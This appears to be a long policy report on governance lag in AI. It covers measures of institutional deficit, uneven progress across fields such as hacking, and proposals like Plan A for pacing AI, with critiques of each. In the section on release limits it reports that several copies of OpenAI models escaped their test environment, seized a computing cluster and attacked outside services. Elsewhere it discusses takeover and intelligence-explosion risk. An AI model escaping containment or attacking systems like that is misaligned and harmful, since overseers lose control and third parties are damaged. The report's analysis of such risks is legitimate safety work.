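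### The pacing problem and attempts to measure it

Legal scholars call law's failure to keep up with technology the *pacing problem*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the idea to work by Marchant and colleagues in 2011 and by Bennett Moses in 2007. It often appears beside the *Collingridge dilemma*, described by David Collingridge in 1980. Lawmakers can shape a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. A legislature can therefore shorten its lag by acting early, but it may then adapt to problems that never arrive.

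Scholars of the pacing problem have mostly taken the speed of technology as given and looked for ways to make law faster, so they did not need to measure the change that law had not yet absorbed. Their evidence is often only about speed. Verfassungsblog (2023), for example, notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. These figures show how fast each product spread, but not how much of the resulting change the law had failed to absorb.

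Some scholars doubt that the gap is a measurable quantity. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, warns that describing law and technology as being in a race assumes that the progress of each can be measured. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. Others cause four kinds of problem: a need for new rules, uncertainty about what existing rules mean, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that no longer serve a purpose. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that new technologies prompt brittle, specialised rules that displace older and better principles. Some of these rules ban things that general law already prohibits.

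A deficit exists only where existing rules and practices handle the new capability badly, and whether they do must be judged case by case. The absence of an AI statute therefore doesn't show a deficit. The appeals judge in the ROSS case, for example, found an ordinary copyright dispute and needed no new law to decide it.

The closest thing to a measurement of this backlog is the Governance Lag Index in Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, a small self-published project. It lists 90 AI failures and vulnerabilities from 2013 to early 2026, and records when someone first documented each one and when a regulator became able to enforce a rule against it. Only nine had an enforceable rule, which took a median of 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. On average, the list gained about seven problems a year, and regulators became able to enforce rules against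 fewer than one a year.

The list can't confirm this apparent ceiling, because many of its entries are recent and some may never need a rule of their own. The median covers only the nine finished cases, so it will probably rise if governments eventually deal with the rest. The shortest lag was 65 days, for a recall of Waymo's self-driving cars after a near miss with a school bus. The US road safety regulator already had the authority it needed. The count gives every problem equal weight, whether it affects one robot in a laboratory or every chatbot in use.

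*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) has a more careful plan for measuring the lag in robotics, but leaves the measurements to later work. Liu would time three delays separately: how long it takes for the effects of new robots to become visible, for institutions to respond, and for support to reach affected workers. Liu would not count public statements or early consultations as a response. Liu would also measure what share of robots the reporting covers, because a regulator could respond quickly to everything reported to it even if that was very little.

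Regulators' own activity is easier to count. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* found that AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterwards. Governments evidently responded, but an announcement and a working inspection regime each count as one event. Regulators' performance has no agreed measure either, although investigation speed and staff numbers are candidates.

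Each available indicator covers part of the deficit and has its own way of misleading people.

| Indicator | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known but unpatched flaws | Work waiting for security teams | Rises when AI finds flaws that were always there |
| Pending court cases | Disputes without an answer | Settlements shorten the queue without clarifying the law |
| Overdue rules and standards | Promises that regulators have missed | Lawmakers can move the deadline, and rules nobody promised are missing |
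| Documented failures without enforcement | Risks that no regulator can act on | Depends on who draws up the list |
| Displaced workers waiting for support | Adjustment in the labour market | Misses people whose tasks changed but who kept their jobs |

The first weakness matters a great deal in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. When defenders discover an old flaw, the recorded backlog grows even though the software is no worse than before. The danger grows only if attackers also become more likely to find the flaw. A count of flaws that attackers are already exploiting would be closer to the real deficit but give less warning.

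Counting overdue rules has the opposite problem, because the backlog can shrink while the deficit stays the same. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months, those duties were no longer almost due, but nobody had adapted any further. eTrade for all interprets the delay as a sign of a gap between what regulators want to do and what they can do. A more accurate indicator would measure delay from the original deadline.

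None of these figures is in doublings, so they can't go straight into the formula. One way to convert them is to ask which generation of AI an institution can handle. Suppose tests show that a hospital's defences hold against AI systems with a one-hour time horizon and fail against stronger ones. If current systems have a 16-hour horizon, the hospital is four doublings behind. Repeating the tests every year would show whether it was catching up. This method works best for security, where testers can stage an attack, and would be much harder to use for a court or a school.

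### Whether old deficits disappear by themselves

One could object that institutions will never need to make most of the adjustments in the backlog, since nobody now needs, for example, a rule written for GPT-3. If so, adding up every missed adjustment exaggerates the problem.

The model can include this. Suppose a fifth of the deficit becomes irrelevant each year, in addition to the fifth that institutions absorb. At 1.71 doublings a year, the deficit then settles at 1.71 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 4.3 doublings instead of 8.6. The objection matters even more with a ceiling of one doubling a year, because the deficit then settles at 0.71 ÷ 0.2 = 3.6 doublings instead of growing forever.

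Whether a problem lapses depends on whether the harm goes away with the old technology. Bennett Moses gives an example of each outcome. The mailbox rule in contract law settles when a posted acceptance takes effect, and it has become less important now that most messages arrive instantly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which people then did on tape. When copying moved to the internet, the Act covered hardly any of it, but copyright owners were still losing money.

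The Act also shows that new technology can undo adaptation that institutions have already completed. Barbed wire did this to an older set of laws. Some American states had protected cattle drovers by letting farmers claim for damage only if they had put up a proper fence. Once barbed wire made fences cheap, farmers could enclose large areas, and the laws no longer kept the land open. If each new doubling of AI capability undid half a doubling of earlier adaptation, the deficit would rise from 4.3 doublings to 6.4.

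Anyone tracking the backlog should remove an item only after checking that the harm has gone, and should add laws and defences that have stopped working. In security the check is fairly simple, because a flaw in a program stops mattering once nobody runs the program. In a hospital, that may be many years after the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches.

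## When AI improves much faster in some fields than in others

The calculations so far have used one growth rate for all of AI, but AI improves at very different speeds in different fields, and different institutions have to adapt to each. A hospital's security team has to keep up with AI's ability to hack, and a road safety regulator with its ability to drive. Even if average progress stays within a set limit, one of these institutions can keep falling further behind.

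### How uneven progress is

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the widest range of fields. Two newer sources give figures for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates how fast the time horizon is growing on security tasks and on software tasks from METR's data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals.

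| Field | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | 16 times | Up to 2025 |
| Software | 4.2 months | 7 times | Late 2024 to 2026 |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4.7 months | 6 times | Late 2024 to February 2026 |
| Hacking (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months | 4 times | 2024 to 2026 |
| Self-driving | About 20 months | 1.5 times | Up to 2025 |

The estimates use different tests and success rates, so small differences between them mean little, but some are large enough to matter a great deal. At these rates, the time horizon grows 256-fold in two years for mathematics and 2.3-fold for self-driving, which is the closest thing to robotics in METR's comparison. AI may already be improving at hacking faster than AISI estimated, because two models released after the estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted.

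AI can also lag in one field while improving there about as fast as in others. In 2025 its time horizon for operating a computer through the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software or mathematics, but was growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that it was about two years behind. Institutions that deal with this kind of work therefore have about two extra years to prepare, but will then face a similar pace of change.

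Open-ended work has no reliable doubling time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that companies report for their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, a gap of about five doublings. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. This matters for a limit on growth, which a constant gap would not affect.

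### Why checkable tasks advance faster

Reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks, works best when a computer can judge each attempt. A program can run tests on code or check a mathematical answer against the correct one within seconds, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. Newsroom America notes that this training is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Success at hacking is probably easy to check, since an attack either gets into the system or fails, so AI is likely to improve quickly in one of the most dangerous fields.

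Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the scores of about 7,000 models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and checked whether it changed as methods improved. The best score hardly changed on four of six tests, including one of graduate-level science questions, but it kept rising in mathematics. After pretraining, models were already close to their best possible score on knowledge tests but well below it in mathematics, so most of the gain in mathematics came from later training. A cap on pretraining compute would therefore restrain some abilities much more than others.

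The available data probably understate how uneven progress is. Researchers prefer to test AI on tasks that are easy to run and score, and those are also the easiest to train on. METR points out that benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

AI is also improving at open-ended work. METR's staff had no use for the AI-designed evaluations mentioned earlier, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, which would make it hard for a regulator to limit the rate of progress there.

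### An average that hides a failure

The numbers in the next example are invented, but the growth rates are near the measured ones. All figures except the lags are in doublings. The deficit and tolerable growth come from the same formulas as before.

| Field | Institution | Growth a year | Lag | Deficit | Tolerated deficit | Tolerable growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Hospital security teams | 3 | 2 years | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
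| Office work | Labour market | 1 | 5 years | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Driving | Road safety regulator | 0.5 | 4 years | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | – | 1.5 | – | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

The hospitals are six doublings behind, twice what people accept, even though AI on average grows exactly as fast as society can tolerate and the average deficit is below the average tolerated deficit. The hospitals' defences suit attackers whose AI has 1/64 of the current time horizon, while the accepted limit is 1/8. If the security teams can absorb at most two doublings a year, they fall another doubling behind every year, even as average growth stays at 1.5 doublings a year.

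An average also lets companies offset fast progress in one field with slow progress in another. If they gave up on self-driving altogether, AI's hacking ability could double 3.5 times a year without exceeding the limit.

### Weighting the fields

Regulators could give dangerous fields more weight. Suppose hacking counts for half of the index and the other two fields for a quarter each. The index then grows by

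0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.9 doublings a year

which is over a limit of 1.5. However, companies could get back to 1.5 by stopping all progress in office work and driving while hacking went on growing by three doublings a year. Even if hacking counted for three quarters of the index, it could still grow by two. The index protects the hospitals fully only if hacking has all the weight, and then it isn't an index any more.

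Choosing weights raises what economists call the *index-number problem*. Statisticians who measure inflation have to decide how much each product counts, and people's purchases change along with prices. Regulators would face the same problem if they weighted fields of AI by how much people use them, because use changes as AI improves. Suppose security work rises from 10 to 60 percent of AI use while writing falls from 90 to 40 percent, and AI improves by 3 doublings a year in security and 0.5 in writing. Overall progress is 0.75 doublings a year with the old weights, half the limit of 1.5, and 2 doublings a year with the new weights, a third over the limit.

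Shoppers tend to switch to products that have become relatively cheaper, so an outdated basket overstates the rise in the cost of living. In contrast, old weights probably understate AI progress, because people use AI more in the fields where it has improved most. A common compromise, the Törnqvist index, averages the old and new weights and gives 1.4 here. That is a reasonable summary of AI progress, but using AI for writing does not make hospitals any safer.

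The tests behind an index also need updating, and they become outdated first in the fields that move fastest. The longest task in AISI's set takes a human expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task set. When regulators replace an old test, they would have to run the same models on both versions, because they could otherwise mistake a difference between the tests for a change in AI.

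### One strict limit or several

A stricter approach is to slow all AI progress until no field exceeds its tolerable growth. Dividing each field's growth by its tolerable growth gives 2 for hacking and 0.5 for office work and driving, so all of AI has to slow down because of hacking. The fastest-growing field need not have the highest ratio. Mathematics may grow fastest, for example, but few institutions would struggle to adapt to new theorems.

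The table compares this approach with an index and with a separate limit for each field. The middle columns give growth in doublings a year.

| Remedy | Hacking | Office work | Driving | Security teams' deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index with equal weights | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| One limit, set by hacking | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Separate limits | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

A single limit protects the hospitals but halves progress in two fields that were causing no problems. Separate limits protect the hospitals equally well without slowing the other fields, so they are the best choice if they work.

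Separate limits for each field require a good measurement in every field that has one. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every eight months, or 1.5 times a year, which is exactly the limit in the example. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 2.6 doublings a year. Within three months, a regulator relying on AISI would have gone from reporting full compliance to reporting that progress was 70 percent over the limit.

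### Whether companies can hold back a single ability

General training raises many abilities at once, so a company may be unable to slow progress in hacking alone. The best evidence comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, an *open-weight* model that anyone can download and run. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

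The cuts worked, but they removed only a sixth of the gain in percentage points. Comparing this with a growth limit requires converting the scores to doublings of task length, which can be done roughly with METR's data. In METR's software tests, doubling the length of a task multiplies a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. Kimi K3's odds of failure on Moonshot's test were about 2 to 1. They fell to about 1 to 10 without the cuts and 1 to 4 with them. If Moonshot's test behaves like METR's, the new model would have gained 4.9 doublings without the cuts and 3.6 with them, so the cuts would have removed about a quarter of the progress.

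In the three-field example, cuts of that size every year would slow AI progress in hacking from 3 doublings a year to 2.2. To get down to 1.5, companies would also have to slow general training by nearly a third. AI progress in office work would then be about 0.7 doublings a year, compared with 0.5 under the single strict limit and 1 if separate limits worked perfectly.

This may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the cuts reduce the growth of hacking ability year after year. They may only have lowered that ability once, by 1.3 doublings. At the pace AISI measured, AI would regain that much in about six months and then continue improving as before. We can't tell which is true from one release, so Moonshot would have to make similar cuts in several generations of models and publish the scores with and without them.

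Most of the gain probably survived because hacking relies on ordinary programming skill. A model that can repair a flaw in code has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of AI coding agents, less than a percentage point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Hacking ability can still fall behind even when developers don't deliberately limit it. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the real gap is larger than it looks from the step counts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a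 wide margin* suggests that the gap may be due to distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. A model trained that way would presumably learn less about hacking if the original model refused to help with it.

One company's restraint does little if its rivals don't do the same. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can download a stronger alternative. Neither company can recall its model once people have copies.

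### Limits on who gets the model

Companies can also leave a dangerous ability in place and restrict access to it. They might offer the full model only to vetted security teams and give the public a version that blocks requests for help with attacks. Defenders then have a head start, which counts against their lag:

deficit = growth × (lag − head start)

Attackers can catch up when an open-weight model reaches the same level. AISI found that the best open model it tested in 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. For the hospitals in the example, a head start of 4 to 7 months would reduce the deficit from 6 doublings to between 4.3 and 5, still well above 3. The US government's early access programme gives 30 days, which would reduce the deficit only to about 5.8.

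A team that can adapt within four months would have no deficit, so restricted release helps the fastest defenders most. It also helps only those who get access. A hospital without access gets no head start unless its software suppliers have access, and even then it still has to install their patches.

None of this covers what happens inside AI companies. Fist and Khan recount that in July 2026, several copies of OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A rule about customers would have made no difference, because the models had not been released.

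Release limits also don't cover AI research, which may matter more than any other field because it speeds up the rest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could release none of its new models and still keep accelerating its research this way. A separate limit on AI research would have to apply to a company's internal use of its models.

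### Whether unevenness helps

Some unevenness may be good for society. If AI improves quickly in fields where institutions adapt easily and slowly in dangerous ones, people get many of the benefits and still have time to prepare for the harms. Fist and Khan want policy to encourage this by restricting only the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm, and putting some of the freed resources into applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

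The plan depends on separating the helpful ability from the harmful one, which is difficult in cybersecurity. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents with offensive skills, because they have long found weaknesses by attacking their own systems, and human testers can't match the scale of automated attacks. If so, holding back hacking ability would hold back defence too. Restricting access to the skill suits this field better than removing it from the model, because defenders can then use it before attackers have it.

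Uneven progress may itself be dangerous in biology, because it could help attackers sooner than defenders. AI can already design working virus genomes, and it does much better than human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Fist and Khan worry that defences, such as better protective equipment, might not be ready in time. People have to manufacture and distribute that equipment, and AI has improved much less at physical work than at work on a computer.

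Progress may also speed up in the slow fields. In 2025 METR had data on too few fields with short time horizons to tell whether they would catch up or stagnate. If computer use is two years behind software and improving just as fast, a labour market that takes five years to adjust gets only two extra years, less than half the time it needs.

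## The cost of going too slowly, and how the 2026 proposals choose a pace

Every limit calculated so far is a maximum. A regulator who cared only about adaptation would always prefer slower AI progress, down to none at all. The reasons for a minimum speed are that people miss out on benefits while they wait, they remain exposed to other dangers that AI could have reduced, and the slowdown may collapse before anyone has made good use of it.

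### Deadlines and running costs

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed plan for a slowdown, called Plan A. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which arrives in 2040. The group's *AI 2040* puts its arrival in 2030 if governments do nothing. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) why the delay should not be much longer.

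The biggest danger is that the agreement falls apart. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about 30 years between them, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, blames growing international tension for the recent loss of such agreements, including New START, which expired in February. If agreements fail at random and last 30 years on average, one has a 72 percent chance of surviving its first decade and a 51 percent chance of surviving two decades. If they last ten years on average, the chances are 37 and 14 percent. There are too few precedents to tell which average is closer, and AI Futures Project's *Plan A* suggests a more serious study of how long such deals last.

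Hidden projects set a second deadline. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. A country that hid the rest could use them to work towards an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Alexander reports an estimate that this would take more than a decade. The AI Futures Project's central guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power slows an explosion sixfold, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. As a rough check, if an explosion would take one year with all the world's chips, it would take 26 years with 1.5 percent of them on the central guess, and 10 to 44 years across the range.

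Improvements in chips and algorithms create a third deadline. Once someone can train dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department, inspectors can no longer find every project. Alexander expects this to happen within a few decades.

The other harms of going slowly have no deadline but grow every year. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which better AI might help prevent. If such dangers carry a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and AI could remove them, a ten-year delay adds about two percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI itself by enough to outweigh both that added risk and the lost medical and economic benefits.

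### Whether any speed satisfies both limits

A deadline implies a minimum speed only if AI has to reach some level before it passes. In that case

minimum rate = progress still needed ÷ time available

Suppose people want AI to advance by ten more doublings because they think it could then solve alignment, and they expect the agreement to last 15 years. AI has to progress by at least 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 doublings a year, or one every 18 months. But if a legislature has a five-year lag and a tolerated deficit of three doublings, AI can progress by at most 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, so no pace meets both requirements. If the agreement lasted 20 years, one doubling every 24 months would be enough, and any pace between one doubling every 20 months and one every 24 months would work.

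When the limits conflict, governments can speed up the legislature, accept a larger deficit, find a way to make the agreement last, or settle for less capable AI. The minimum speed applies only to people who want the ten doublings.

The design of the agreement also affects the deadlines. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart at once if the agreement broke down. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then give its owner a much bigger advantage. The proposal would relax the first deadline, which depends on how long the agreement holds, but make the second, which depends on hidden projects, more serious.

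### Where Plan A's numbers come from

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the US government makes only good decisions and China behaves as its authors expect it would. The two countries first stop training new models, declare their chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Training resumes in January 2030 under a ceiling on capability, which the countries raise together and by the same amount. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. Millions of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centers. Around 2040, people trust the systems enough to hand them control of functions such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

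| Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|
| How fast the ceiling rises | Roughly the historic pace of AI progress, as long as it is safe |
| A pause at the level of top experts | People can probably contain such systems even if they are misaligned |
| About a decade in total | Time for alignment research, before the agreement decays or a hidden project succeeds |
| Robot and compute production grow at most fourfold a year | Faster growth could destabilise countries or the balance between them |

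In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A's intended pace as closer to that of the last couple of decades than to runaway self-improvement. From 2019 to 2025, AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months. If Plan A means that speed, it is nearly three times as fast as the legislature in the example can tolerate. Many institutions were already falling behind at the historic pace.

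The year 2040 is less firm than the title suggests. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and would accept a wait until 2100 if the trusted systems recommended it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of the Kokotajlo interview, add that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. After a successful handover, AI could prevent the agreement from collapsing. But while alignment is unsolved, the agreement keeps ageing and hidden projects continue, so the reasons for a deadline apply in full.

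The fourfold cap is the plan's most exact number, but Kokotajlo says it is not among the core principles. In the story, AI and robots make the economy grow so fast that worried governments start selling a limited number of permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by the blogger Peter McCluskey, gives the figures for 2032: the US is allowed 80 million robots and 5 billion GPUs (measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents), and a robot permit costs about $200,000. The caps hold economic growth to about one doubling a year.

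One reason for the limits is the balance of power. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold within ten years. That explains why the countries would want similar growth rates, but not why the limit should be fourfold instead of twofold or tenfold.

The cap would also do little to restrain robot production unless AI made manufacturing grow much faster than it does now. It allows fourfold growth a year, which means doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates, from comparable industries, that output could double every 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot and every five to eight months for four-legged ones. Building a new factory alone takes 6 to 12 months in China and over two years in most Western countries. Regulators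 would also have to decide what to count. They can compare chips by calculations per second, but the AI Futures Project admits that robots have no natural measure of performance.

### How far Plan A allows for institutions

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasons given for Plan A include governments' lack of time to deal with policy, along with loss of control, concentrated power and mass job losses. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. But none of the choices in the table starts from how long a legislature or a court needs.

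Plan A would be extremely demanding for them. In its scenario, US output grows by a bit over 80 percent a year from 2033. At 85 percent, a law that took five years to pass would take effect in an economy 22 times as large as when lawmakers started on it. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and most income comes from a "citizen's dividend" that Congress would have had to create in time. McCluskey expects a large labour shock around 2031 if governments do nothing, and points out that a cap on robots in 2032 would be late to address it.

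Kokotajlo expects AI advisers to help people keep up, with society changing faster than it does now but still much more slowly than the technology, and expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary". McCluskey agrees that AI will make political decisions more thoughtful, but thinks that in Plan A this happens only just in time. The plan probably depends on AI helping institutions adapt several times faster, which nobody has yet observed.

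The regulator may be the first institution to fall behind. The commenter who wanted to destroy chip factories imagined the American AI agency with 200 staff, because an organisation can hardly more than double in size each year. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and rivals copy it. The agency spots a possible safety problem a month later and needs another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

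Plan A's growth figures support the worry about staffing. In the plan, the world's stock of computing power grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year from 2030 to 2033, or about 126-fold in three years. An agency that doubled its staff every year would grow only eightfold in that time, so each employee would have about 16 times as much computing power to oversee. AI assistants might let employees keep up, but the commenter did not expect them to fix the agency's dysfunction.

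### Davidson's objection

The same growth in hardware worries Forethought researcher Tom Davidson for a different reason. Plan A holds back software while companies keep adding chips, which creates a very large compute overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

Davidson starts from the plan's own figures. Three years of growth at 0.7 OOMs a year make the stock of compute about 100 times larger by 2033. One more such year and six years at about 0.2 OOMs multiply it by roughly another 100 by 2040. (The later rate happens to match Nardo's 2023 target, though Nardo's applied to single training runs.) Davidson then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast:

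speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. The table also shows the results for the AI Futures Project's central guess of six and for the ends of its range.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
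|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally, because some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips a company has. But even 30 days would be far too short for any legislature or court to adapt. The extra time that the slowdown had provided would be of little use against capabilities that arrived within a month.

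If compute is estimated to matter a lot, hidden projects would need longer, so governments can choose a slower pace. But the intelligence explosion would also be faster if the agreement broke down.

Plan A proposes destroying the new computing power if the agreement fails. America's new data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada, within America's. Davidson doubts that either country could detect cheating and respond within days, or that it would choose to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter a country from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centers too. By the time it responded, it might also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots, and lose most of its own economy in return.

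Davidson would rather stop adding hardware and let software improve slowly. One danger is that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Another is that smaller models with more advanced methods may reason in ways that people cannot read. But governments could add chips later if the approach failed, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy valuable data centers. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A overall and thinks the objection matters less to anyone who considers an AI takeover nearly certain without a deal.

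McCluskey replies that what people know about alignment when the explosion begins may matter more than its speed, which Davidson treats as a major cause of the danger. People would know more about alignment in 2033 than in 2030. An explosion also doesn't have to run at its maximum speed, since both people and AI systems have some influence over it. McCluskey concludes only that the risk of letting compute grow is very uncertain.

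The reply is stronger on alignment than on adaptation. Three years of research could well make a two-week explosion less likely to end in disaster than a one-year explosion today. But that research would not help a hospital install better defences within those two weeks, so the reply is little reassurance to someone who supports a slowdown mainly to give institutions time to adapt.

Plan A takes the objection seriously. *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan, explains Larsen's view that building data centers makes sense only if fast scaling brings large advantages and both inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Someone who worked on Plan A for months prefers a version that restricts compute and lets algorithms improve, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

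### Proposals without a speed

Most other proposals specify what should trigger a slowdown but not how fast AI should then progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, makes 23 recommendations. These include setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and moving resources into spreading useful AI and making society more resilient. Companies would decide the pace of everything below the thresholds. The paper also recommends that the US use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

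This approach comes closer than Plan A to treating lags as something to shorten. But the recommendations also call on Congress to make sure companies can build data centers in America. If a threshold later stopped part of the research, anyone who broke the rule could use the data centers already built, so Davidson's objection would apply too, though on a smaller scale.

In a joint statement in September 2026, state lawmakers called for an agreed framework for pacing AI progress. They left the target rate to whoever negotiates the framework and did not propose their own legislatures' timetables as a measure of how fast AI should go.

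Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, comes closest to proposing an adaptation rule. In a statement reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Hammond argues that human delays used to leave a natural gap between models, which gave researchers and society time to test them and strengthen their defences. If AI takes over the research, a step that used to take three to six months might take a day. Hammond wants companies to create artificial "buffers" between large steps, through an industry body that could coordinate delays. The length of a buffer would in effect be an adaptation lag, but Hammond doesn't specify how long it should be.

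Dean Ball, who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. For an institution that is already falling behind, such a slowdown would only limit how quickly it falls further behind.

### Those who oppose slowing down

*The Pacing of the Frontier* sorts objections to a pause into three kinds. The first is that countries and companies cannot coordinate, which is an objection about feasibility. The second is that the benefits are too large to give up, which is a reason to set a high minimum speed. The third is that AI will not become powerful enough to need a pause, which would mean there won't be much to adapt to.

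NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, makes the first kind of objection. It argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. It also argues that arms control is a poor model, because treaties count and cap weapons, while AI is a general technology whose strength depends on chips, factories and talent. On this view, competition should set the pace, and the paper offers no target rate.

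Plan A tries to answer the objection by having both countries slow down and inspect each other. Davidson worries that sharing algorithms and letting China build more data centers would remove much of America's lead, but thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. Even without a treaty, the objection may be weaker than it sounds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, argues that US regulation would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the argument gets weaker as Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

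### Bostrom's calculation

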